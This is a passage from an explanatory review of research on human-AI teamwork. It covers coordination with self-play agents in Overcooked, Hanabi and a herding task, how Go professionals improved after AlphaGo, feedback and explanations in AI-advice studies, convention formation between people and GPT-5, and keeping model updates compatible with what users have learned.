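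Nalepka and colleagues also measured how rigidly each team played. They numbered every combination of a player's position, direction and held object, then looked for moments when both players returned to combinations they had been in before. Their measure was the share of these repeats that continued for at least one more step, which was 73.3% with the self-play agent and 66.0% with the human-aware one. Because standing still also counts as repetition, the researchers ran the analysis again without the moments in which nobody acted, and the difference remained (79.1% against 73.3%).

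More rigid teams served fewer soups with either agent, but rigidity may not be the cause. A team that keeps getting stuck in the same corridor will both repeat itself and serve fewer soups.

The true loss might be larger than 26%. The researchers dropped 16 games in which the team served two soups or fewer because they considered the person not engaged. Some of these people may have been trying hard with an agent they could not work with. The study also did not test pairs of people, so it cannot show how far either kind of mixed team fell short of a human team.

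### The same policy at two speeds

A self-play agent can choose an action on every frame of a game, which no person can match. Roessling and colleagues trained one self-play policy for Overcooked and tested it in two studies. In the first, it acted on every frame. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals taken from games between people. They analysed 91 people who played with the fast agent, 85 who played with the slow one and 62 pairs of people. Everyone played 20 games.

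The researchers divided the mixed team's average deliveries, $X_{HC}$, by those of the better single-type team, either two people ($X_H$) or two copies of the agent ($X_C$):

$$\hat{p} = \frac{X_{HC}}{\max(X_H, X_C)}$$

A value above 1 would mean that people and agents achieve more together than either kind does alone. The measured value was 0.13 at native speed and 0.75 at human speed.

Slowing the agent made two copies of it much less productive, and their deliveries were the denominator of the ratio in the first study, so the ratio could rise almost sixfold with little change in what the mixed team delivered. Suppose two people deliver 10 soups and two fast copies deliver 50. A ratio of 0.13 then means that the mixed team delivered 6.5. If two slowed copies also deliver 10, a ratio of 0.75 means that the mixed team delivered 7.5, a gain of one soup. Roessling and colleagues give the ratios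 without the average deliveries, but they write that matching the agent's speed to people's "did not improve aggregate team performance".

The division of labour did change. With the fast agent, people added more onions and plated and delivered more soup than their partner did. With the slow agent, the work was more balanced and the roles were clearer, with the agent contributing most to the onions and people doing more of the plating.

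The faster agent may have done a smaller share of the work because it had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, so a person who stood still for many frames was unfamiliar. Carroll and colleagues' planner failed in a similar way because it relied on a partner who always took the fastest path. Speed and strategy are hard to separate completely, because the strategy a policy learns is partly fitted to the pace of its training partners.

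The second study also offers evidence that speed and skill don't explain the whole loss. Teams of two people and teams of two slowed copies did equally well ($p = 0.99$), but teams of one person and one slowed copy did worse than either ($p = 0.04$ and $p = 0.03$). Both kinds of player were evidently capable of the task at this pace, and the loss appeared only in mixed teams. Conflicting conventions would produce this pattern, as would an agent that copes badly with situations that a copy of itself would never create.

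These p-values are just below the usual threshold, and the researchers removed many participants, including 102 of the 226 people recruited for the human pairs. They also ran the two speeds as separate studies, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparison.

An agent's skill can also hide poor coordination. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents the software behind the timing study and includes an Overcooked experiment with an agent that could do most of the work alone. People tended to deliver dishes and leave the onions to the agent, but this made no visible difference to the score. A team like this would appear to lose very little, even if the person had not understood the agent's strategy.

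### Similar scores, different opinions

Hanabi players take turns, so an agent's speed matters much less. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 experiment, 29 people each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program, without knowing which was which. The two agents performed about equally well when paired with copies of themselves, averaging 24.1 and 23.0 points. With people, their scores did not differ significantly ($p = 0.709$).

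People nevertheless preferred SmartBot. When they compared the two agents on eight questions afterwards, they significantly favoured SmartBot on seven, including which agent they trusted more, understood better and found more reliable. They had no clear preference on the question about mental workload.

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, but all three still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had earned 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

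Experienced players were the most critical of the Other-Play agent, while beginners and experts gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts normally rely on recognising familiar situations, which helps much less with an unpredictable partner. Consistent with this, more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. However, the correlations between experience and score were close (0.25 and 0.19), so this is weak evidence that experience helped less with Other-Play.

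Some teams may also have scored lower because people disliked the Other-Play agent. After the agent ignored several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Comments like this led the researchers to think some people found the agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. The experiment cannot show how much this lowered their scores.

The similar scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because a study of 29 people could have missed a real difference of a few points per game. Hanabi scores vary a great deal, and one person's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points. An ordinary self-play agent, which lacks Other-Play's protection against arbitrary conventions, might well have done worse than SmartBot on points as well.

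### Which agents people like

The same group ran a much larger follow-up study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 241 participants played Hanabi with two agents from a pool of eight, four games with each. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants then rated their teamwork, how well they and the agent understood each other, and how predictable and trustworthy the agent was. The researchers added these answers together to get one teamwork rating.

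The score that a person and an agent earned together predicted this rating only weakly. The correlation was 0.35, so scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Excluding one agent that played at random and did badly on everything lowered the correlation to 0.20, or about 4% of the variation. People cared about more than the result, even though the researchers paid them a dollar for each point of their average score.

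Off-Belief Learning agents, which learn to read hints literally before building any conventions, received some of the highest ratings. A learned agent can therefore be at least as popular as a hand-written one, which the first study left open. The Other-Play agent and SmartBot received similar ratings this time. Part of the change may be because the first study's sample leaned towards experienced players, who disliked Other-Play most.

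To find out what annoyed people, the researchers gave them a button to press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the clicks after a played card, the agent should have known that the card would not fit. In 13% of the clicks after a discard, it should have known that the card was playable. These mistakes accounted for many of the complaints, even though each kind makes up roughly 1% of moves or less in games between the better agents. People can notice them without knowing the agent's conventions.

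Siu and colleagues estimate that the teamwork rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each percentage-point increase in the rate of discarding playable cards. This goes beyond their data, because the rates for all agents except the random one were between 0% and 0.5%. The estimate also rests on only seven agents, which differed in many other ways. To show that these mistakes cause the dislike, an experimenter would need to add or remove them in one agent without changing the rest of its play.

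Ratings also mix several kinds of judgement. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires to separate them. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers the partner, for example whether it was predictable and made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale covers whether the person felt part of a team and whether each side supported the other. The researchers tested the scales on 409 people in three studies and report that scores on both differed between better and worse partners.

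In one of these studies, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a hand-written agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Attig and colleagues expected people to rate the learned agent lowest because its play would be harder to interpret. But the learned agent had trained with the hand-written agent, not by self-play. Just before filling in the questionnaires, participants found out whether they had played with a person or a program, so their general opinion of AI could have influenced how they rated the human partner against the two agents.

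A researcher could use the two scales to check whether people dislike a self-play agent mainly because they can't predict it. If so, explaining the agent's conventions should raise its ratings. An explanation probably wouldn't raise them much if people can already predict the agent but feel that it ignores them.

### What a partner's hints are worth

Team scores and ratings do not show whether the partners understood each other's signals. The convention gap, which Fukushima and Puphal used to find individual conventions, comes closer. For $N$ plays, it is

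$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

$\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that card $i$ will not fit, given the cards the player can see and the literal content of the hints. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the card did not fit and 0 if it did.

Fukushima and colleagues give an example in which hints have established that a card is red or blue and not a 1. The red stack needs a 2 next and the blue stack needs a 4. Given the cards in view, the card could be any of eight: the red 2, 3, 4 or 5, the blue 2 or 5, or one of two blue 4s. Three of the eight would fit, so playing the card has a 62.5% chance of failure. If only one in eight such plays actually failed, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates would be 50 percentage points, and the player's success would have to come from something beyond the literal hints.

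The researchers calculated the gap for games between people on a public website and for 2,035 games from a 2017 experiment, in which 228 people played with one of three agents. Small mismatches in the table come from rounding.

| Whose plays | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People playing with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People playing with an agent | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
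| – with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| – with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| – with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three agents but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The agents differ mainly in how they choose hints. Outer gives information that its partner lacks. Intentional picks an action for its partner and looks for a hint that will prompt that action. Full chooses hints the same way and also treats the person's hints as requests.

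Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's hand than the other agents' hints did, but evidently helped people less. When people played a card right after a hint from Outer, they failed 30.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% after a hint from Full and 8.3% after one from Intentional.

The original experimenters chose the agent at random for every game, so people could not pick the partner they found easiest. Many participants played with more than one agent, and all 22 who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. Differences between people therefore cannot explain the result, although practice might have affected it. Two enthusiasts accounted for 53% of the plays with agents, but the overall gap was still 14.6 points when the researchers gave every participant equal weight.

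All three agents followed hand-written rules rather than learning by self-play. The range from 14.4% to 34.4% therefore shows how much a partner's signalling helps a person, but it doesn't measure how much teams lose because of self-play. The difference between 26.2 and 16.4 points doesn't measure that loss either, because the human pairs came from a website whose community teaches shared conventions.

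A large gap does not prove that the person understood their partner. If an agent hints only at playable cards and a person plays every card it hints at, the person will succeed more often than the literal information predicts, even without thinking about the agent's intentions. A larger gap also doesn't always mean a better team. People had the largest gap with Full but the highest average score with Intentional, at 12.1 points when a lost game counted as zero.

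People went wrong with agents when they played cards that no hint had touched. In human pairs, 68.5% of these plays should have failed, but only 22.3% did. With agents, 72.2% of people's plays like this should have failed, and 84.3% did. One likely reason is that agents tend to point out playable cards, so the cards they leave alone are less likely to be playable than a literal count suggests. Some people may also have expected a convention such as the finesse, which the agents did not use. Either way, the person misread the agent, but these cards made up only 5% of people's plays with agents.

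### Self-play partners in the herding task

The herding experiment included a self-play agent, and all the agents in it moved in the same way, which rules out some of the other explanations. Of the 62 people in bin Kamruddin and colleagues' analysis, 22 worked with an agent that followed a heuristic, a simple rule taken from human play. Another 20 worked with a "human-sensitive" agent, which had trained alongside the heuristic agent, and 20 worked with a self-play agent.

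The heuristic agent goes for targets that lie in roughly the same direction from the centre of the field as the agent itself, and leaves those nearer its partner. The researchers scored how human each agent's choices were by comparing the order and timing of its targets with those of 21 people who had started the same trials from the same place. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

The agents differed most clearly when there were five targets on the field. The heuristic agent then scored 0.029 more than the human-sensitive agent and 0.060 more than the self-play agent, and all three pairwise differences were significant.

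The agents' human partners showed no such pattern. People paired with the self-play agent chose targets about as typically as those paired with the heuristic agent, with no significant difference for any number of targets. Their paths across the field did not differ significantly either. The only significant difference was in the five-target trials, where people paired with the human-sensitive agent made less typical choices than those paired with the heuristic agent.

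bin Kamruddin and colleagues suggest that people may have compensated for the self-play agent's unusual choices, but they did not test this. People could also have chosen targets as they always would and paid little attention to their partner. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could check whether people changed their plans just after the agent made an unusual choice. The first six trials with the agent would be a good place to look, since people would have been getting used to it then, but the researchers treated them as practice and left them out.

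The preprint compares how closely people and agents resembled human pairs, but not how quickly the teams finished. A team can behave unusually and still be fast, or it can be slow even though the person behaves normally, if the agent keeps chasing the target the person was about to collect. The study is good evidence that self-play produced an unusual strategy in this task, but it doesn't show whether that strategy hurt the teams' performance.

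### An experiment that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the convention, an experimenter needs two agents that follow different conventions but are equally skilled and fail in the same ways. Agents trained separately might differ in skill or in how they fail. The experimenter can instead train one agent in a kitchen whose left half mirrors its right, then make a second by swapping left and right in everything the first one sees and does. If the first agent goes clockwise, the second goes anticlockwise and is otherwise identical, so two copies of either would earn the same average score.

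Everyone first practises with the clockwise agent until their scores level off. The experimenter then randomly gives half the anticlockwise agent and lets the rest continue with the one they know. Any difference in score between the groups comes from the unfamiliar convention. This measures how much the switch lowers scores for people who already have a habit, and a complete beginner might lose less.

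The experimenter would also vary the agent's speed, again at random. The agent should have trained with both fast and slow partners, as Roessling and colleagues recommend, so that a slow partner is not a new situation for it. The experiment might then produce these invented averages, in soups per game:

| | Familiar direction | Unfamiliar direction |
|---|---|---|
| Slow agent | 9 | 6 |
| Fast agent | 5 | 4 |

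Teams make three fewer soups with the unfamiliar convention when the agent is slow, but only one fewer when it is fast, perhaps because people can't coordinate much with a fast agent. Speeding up the agent reduces the total by four soups when the convention is familiar and by two when it isn't. In a case like this, the strategy doesn't account for a fixed percentage of the loss. Teaching people the convention would help little unless the designer also slowed the agent down.

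Studies need to measure each participant's skill separately. Participants could first play a few games with a simple, predictable partner, which would show how well they play when there is little to work out. These games would also help identify people who are slow with the controls.

The effect of dislike is harder to isolate because people may dislike an agent because they lost with it. Asking for ratings before revealing the score would not fully solve this, since people usually have some idea of how the game went. A better test would change something that affects how much people like the agent but not how it plays, such as its name or how the experimenter introduces it. If people score fewer points with the same policy under a less appealing description, dislike itself is reducing the team's score.

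## Disputed question: how fast and how far can people learn?

In the experiment just described, everyone first practises until their scores level off. Nobody knows how long that would take with a self-play agent, or how well the teams would then score. Suppose a person's first game falls six soups short of what they could eventually manage with the agent. If practice halves this shortfall every game, they lose 12 soups in total. If it takes five games to halve, they lose about 46, even though the first game looks the same in both cases.

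Go professionals improved markedly within two years of getting strong programs to study with, while people who played a describing game with a language model still often misunderstood the model after 50 rounds. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups were learning different kinds of things.

### Predicting, coordinating and taking over ideas

A person can make progress with an agent in at least three ways, and each needs its own test:

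- *Predicting the agent.* The person can tell what it will do next. A researcher can pause the game and ask.
- *Coordinating with the agent.* The person's actions fit the agent's, so the team scores more.
- *Taking over the agent's ideas.* The person plays better without the agent, either alone or with somebody else.

People can learn to predict an agent, coordinate with it, or take ideas from it without learning to do the others. Seeing the Minecraft agent's decision tree improved people's predictions but not their teamwork. A cook can learn to keep a corner clear without knowing where the agent is going. Go professionals have taken ideas from programs that were never their teammates, but this doesn't show that they could coordinate with one.

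### Practice with a herding partner

Only some pairs of players in a herding task discover that sweeping around the herd works better than chasing strays. *Employing Models of Human Social Motor Behavior for Artificial Agent Trainers*, by Rigoli, Nalepka and colleagues, describes this discovery as a sudden insight, after which players contain the herd almost every time. These players also seem to realise that one herder can hold the animals together alone by circling them. If people learn in jumps like this, a smooth average curve may hide the difference between those who have made no progress yet and those who have already solved the task.

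For this study, published in 2020, the researchers built an agent to train novices. They didn't use reinforcement learning. Instead, they wrote equations that describe how skilled people move. The agent pursues the furthest target on its side, and a quantity $b$ determines whether it stops beside the target or sweeps back and forth:

$$\dot{b} = -\delta\left[b - \alpha(r - r_\Delta)\right]$$

Here $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, $r$ is the target's distance from the centre of the containment area, and $r_\Delta$ is the distance at which the target counts as gathered. The constants $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are positive, so $b$ moves towards $\alpha(r - r_\Delta)$. While the target is far out, $b$ is positive and acts like friction, so the agent settles beside the target. Once the target is close in, $b$ turns negative and amplifies the movement, so the agent starts to swing from side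 to side, which shows the person the better method when it becomes useful.

The basic task was to hold four targets in place for 20 seconds. A harder version added three more targets one at a time, and another required the pair to move the targets to a new area. Novices who had trained with the agent then played with another person, to test whether they could use the method without it. The agent trained novices about as well as a human expert did.

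*A comparison of dynamical perceptual-motor primitives and deep reinforcement learning* (Rigoli, Patil and colleagues, 2022) added agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. The agents based on human movement were again as effective as human experts at training novices, and participants preferred them to the reinforcement-learning agents. Rigoli's thesis, *Assessing human-like artificial-agents from dynamical models of human perceptual-motor behaviour* (2024), includes this comparison and concludes that reinforcement-learning agents were less human-like and less effective in the more complex training tasks. In simple navigation, however, they could behave much as people do.

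These results suggest that an agent's skill at a task does not make it a good partner to learn from. They are weaker evidence about self-play, because deep reinforcement learning also includes other kinds of training. The model-based agents also had an advantage because their movements came from skilled people, so novices could watch the behaviour they would later need with a human partner. Someone who will keep working with a reinforcement-learning agent might do better to practise with it, but the herding comparison with a self-play agent suggests that they still might not pick up its habits.

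Few of these experiments report how fast people learn. One of the better figures comes from Team Space Fortress, where people with an unchanging partner caught up with the adaptive group in less than 15 minutes. But the task was simple, and not all of the agents' policies came from self-play.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much longer record. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It covered the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from computers.

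To judge a move, the researchers gave the same position to KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. KataGo picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. With these chances in per cent, the Decision Quality Index is

$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{KataGo}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move 49%, the professional scores 97.

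To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a player who left known play at move 10 scored 50. This index should fall over the years even if players stay equally inventive, because the collection of earlier games keeps growing.

The quality of professionals' moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It then rose sharply, as did the novelty index. The averages below come from Shin and colleagues' regression, which controls for differences between players and between stages of the game. They are in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before the strong programs appeared.

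| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move that left known play | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Before the programs appeared, players tended to lose a little ground when they left known play. Afterwards, their moves outside known play were almost as good as the rest. The average gain per move is small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains can add up.

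Professionals might simply have memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- *They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice.* The remaining 60% or so still improved.
- *They looked at later moves.* By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the collection, so players could hardly have memorised a reply. Quality still rose between moves 21 and 50.
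- *They looked at replies to surprises.* When an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, the next move had improved too.
- *They added 600,000 moves from computer games to the collection and dated them just before the programs arrived.* Moves that players had copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. That seems right, but these checks may underestimate its role. A player who memorised another program's recommendation, or KataGo's second choice, would still count as departing from KataGo. The added moves would fill only 10,000 games of 60 moves each, and a professional preparing a favourite opening at home would soon reach positions they don't cover.

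Other evidence suggests that copying plays some part. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. It suggests that players may copy the program's solutions and then pass them on to one another.

### Whether the programs caused the improvement

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in professional Go around 2016 as the cause, although the long flat period makes a coincidence less likely. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty led to better moves. Studying with a program could have both improved players' judgement and encouraged them to experiment, without either effect causing the other.

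According to *Computers and chess masters*, a separate study found that Go players with access to the new software improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who could not use it, did not. This is stronger evidence that the programs caused the improvement, though soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

According to the same review, Choi and colleagues found that move quality began to rise after a free program became available in early 2017. The gain exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

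These were full-time players who already knew the game very well. They could also use a program to analyze any position, and *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that such programs are now ubiquitous in serious study, both for teaching and for reviewing games. A person who has just started playing with an Overcooked agent has neither that expertise nor a program for analysis. Even the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study, who had only a few examples of each idea, saw AlphaZero's calculated lines.

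The professionals also had an easier task in one respect, because they could adopt the ideas they understood and ignore the rest. A good opening move works whether or not the opponent has studied the same program. An agent's teammate can't ignore the parts they don't understand. In Hanabi, a player who understands most of an agent's signaling code can still lose the game by misreading one hint.

The professionals also remained much weaker than the programs. The same history of Go openings gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player beats another, and reports that no person has ever exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

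### Feedback and explanations

A Go professional can review a game with a program to find out how good each move was, but most participants in experiments on AI advice never learn whether they were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed in 2024 and found that only ten included feedback on the correct answer. The typical experiment was a single session with 30 decisions and no practice.

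Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Berger and colleagues call this difference "synergy" and measure it in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the combination matched the better partner.

| Conditions | Estimated synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
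| All with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right. Only the interval for explanations without feedback lies entirely on one side of zero, so the evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with poor results is stronger than the evidence that adding feedback makes the team better than its best member. Among conditions with explanations, feedback was associated with an increase of 0.60 (0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

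Berger and colleagues think explanations help only when people can check them. Suppose an AI system labels a review as positive and highlights the word "great". If the person learns that the review was sarcastic, they can start to distrust that kind of explanation. If they don't learn the correct answer, the highlighted word may only make them more confident in a mistake.

The comparison is between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped people. The pattern remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, but only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. In the press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), carried by the German science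 news service idw, Berger says that learning effects in this field "remain virtually unexplored".

Most of the tasks were also unlike teamwork in Overcooked. In 368 of the 370 conditions, the AI system suggested one or more answers and the person decided what to do with them. For example, participants predicted whether offenders would commit another crime or looked for dangerous items in X-rays of luggage. When the correct answer appeared, they could see whether they or the AI system had been wrong. An Overcooked team sees its score, but a low score doesn't show who caused it or what to change.

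Feedback on a joint task would therefore have to be more specific. After a lost Hanabi game, for instance, the display could show which hint the person misread and what the agent meant by it. None of the studies Berger and colleagues reanalysed included such feedback.

Only three of the ten feedback studies reported how people's use of the AI system changed over time. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that had recorded every decision. Participants gradually learned to side with the better AI system, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. An average over the whole session mixes early mistakes with later improvement, so it may understate what people had learned by the end.

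### Fifty rounds with GPT-5

Feedback was not enough in an experiment where partners had to agree on names for figures. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten tangrams, which are made of simple geometric shapes and look vaguely like people. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out. They swapped roles every round, and both saw whether the choice was right. Each figure came up five times over 50 rounds.

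Two people usually start with long descriptions and soon shorten them to something like "the ice skater". The researchers compared three kinds of pairs: two people, one person and GPT-5 (a language model from OpenAI), and two copies of GPT-5. They kept data from 109 people, who were not told whether their partner was human.

| Pair | Correct in the first ten rounds | Correct by the end | Words per description by the end |
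|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

The two copies began almost as badly as the mixed pairs but were nearly perfect within 40 rounds. They seem to have built their conventions during the game, since a shared habit from training would have helped them from the start. However, their descriptions stayed long and mostly relied on geometry, while people preferred analogies. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

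People reused more of a description's wording if it had worked last time. GPT-5 did the same when describing figures to a copy of itself, but not when describing them to a person. This would make it hard for a person to establish a convention with GPT-5.

In a second experiment, with 142 people, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. Its accuracy with a human partner improved ($p = 0.04$), and its messages became as short as those between people. Mixed pairs were still significantly less accurate than human pairs and repeated fewer of each other's words. Under the same instructions, two copies of GPT-5 were accurate, concise and consistent. Long messages alone therefore can't explain why the mixed pairs did badly. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see, and that forming conventions is a property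 of the pair, not of either member.

The pattern looks much like the one seen in self-play and cross-play, where copies do well together and strangers do badly. But GPT-5 was trained differently, since language models learn to predict text written by people, and developers then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Similar failures can evidently arise without self-play, so a team's poor score alone doesn't show that self-play caused it.

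The experiment is weak evidence of how quickly people would learn a self-play agent's convention. A frozen Hanabi agent that always uses "red" to mean "play your newest card" gives the person many chances to notice the rule. GPT-5's network was fixed too, but its descriptions depended on the conversation so far, so what its partner had to learn may have kept changing. But GPT-5 could in principle have adopted the person's names, which a self-play agent with a fixed code cannot do.

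It is also unclear how much more the mixed pairs would have improved with practice beyond 50 rounds. Their accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points, slightly more than the human pairs' 12, from a much lower start.

Training might remove part of the problem. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Vaduguru and colleagues took models that process text and images and trained them to give descriptions that were short but still understood. After this training, the models developed conventions with human listeners, which they had not done before. The model always did the describing, so it never had to learn a name from a person.

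### When an update breaks what people have learned

Even if people learn an agent's habits, the developer may replace the agent. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with AI systems that classify cases and leave the decision to a person. Someone who has used such a system for a while knows when to trust it. An update can make the system more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases the person no longer checks.

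Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what the user has learned. Let $h_1$ be the old system, $h_2$ the new one and $y$ the right answer for case $x$. The compatibility score is

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases where } h_1(x)=y \text{ and } h_2(x)=y}{\text{number of cases where } h_1(x)=y}$$

It is 1 if the new system still gets right everything that the old one did, and it falls with every new error.

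Suppose the old system gets 80 of 100 images right, and the 20 it gets wrong are all blurred. The user has learned to judge blurred images alone, always correctly, and to accept the system's answer for the others. The team gets all 100 right. The developer can now choose between two updates:

| | Old system | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images right, of 80 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Blurred images right, of 20 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
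| System's total | 80 | 88 | 85 |
| Compatibility score | – | 0.875 | 1 |
| Team's total if the user keeps the old habit | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Update A is the more accurate system, but the team does worse with it because the user still ignores its good answers on blurred images and accepts its ten new errors on clear ones. The loss could disappear if the user learned where the new errors were, but the user would have to build a new mental model to do that.

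Nothing in standard training favours update B. When Bansal and colleagues tested machine-learning methods on three high-stakes classification tasks, the updates were not compatible with the earlier versions. They therefore added a penalty for new errors, meaning mistakes on cases the old system got right. If each error adds 1 to the total that training minimises, and each new error adds a further $\lambda$, the total is $12 + 10\lambda$ for update A and 15 for update B. Training then favours B whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.3. In their tests, the penalty produced updates that were more compatible and still accurate, and developers could adjust how much accuracy they gave up.

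The right balance also depends on the user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) uses the example of a doctor who mainly examines moles on people's faces. New errors on those moles would damage this doctor's trust far more than new errors elsewhere, even if the system improved on average.

A self-play agent has no list of right answers, so the score would need a different form. A developer could compare $J(p_1,h^*)$ with $J(p_2,h^*)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new policies and $h^*$ is the policy of a person who has mastered playing with the old agent. If $J(p_2,h^*)$ is lower, the update hurts that person at first, even if two copies of the new agent outscore two copies of the old one.

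In the kitchen task with eight conventions, suppose the developer retrains the agent from a new random start, and each convention is equally likely. An experienced user who relies on trial and error will lose 35 points on average, as much as a beginner. If the new agent earns one extra point per round once the user has learned its convention, the user needs about 35 successful rounds to make up the loss. The loss will be larger if nobody announces the update, because the user may blame the first failures on their own mistakes and try the old convention again.

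The developer could catch much of this before release by pairing the new agent with the old one. A low score would be a sign that the convention had changed, though a high score would not guarantee that people could play as before. Some training methods also make such changes less likely. Separate runs of Off-Belief Learning reach nearly the same Hanabi policy, so someone who had learned one version could probably play with the next. The developer could instead train the new agent partly with the old one, which would help keep the convention familiar but might preserve a poor one.

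Ideas that people have adopted in their own play are less likely to become obsolete when the AI is updated. A Go professional who learned an opening from one program can keep using it when a new version comes out, because the opening only has to work against human opponents.
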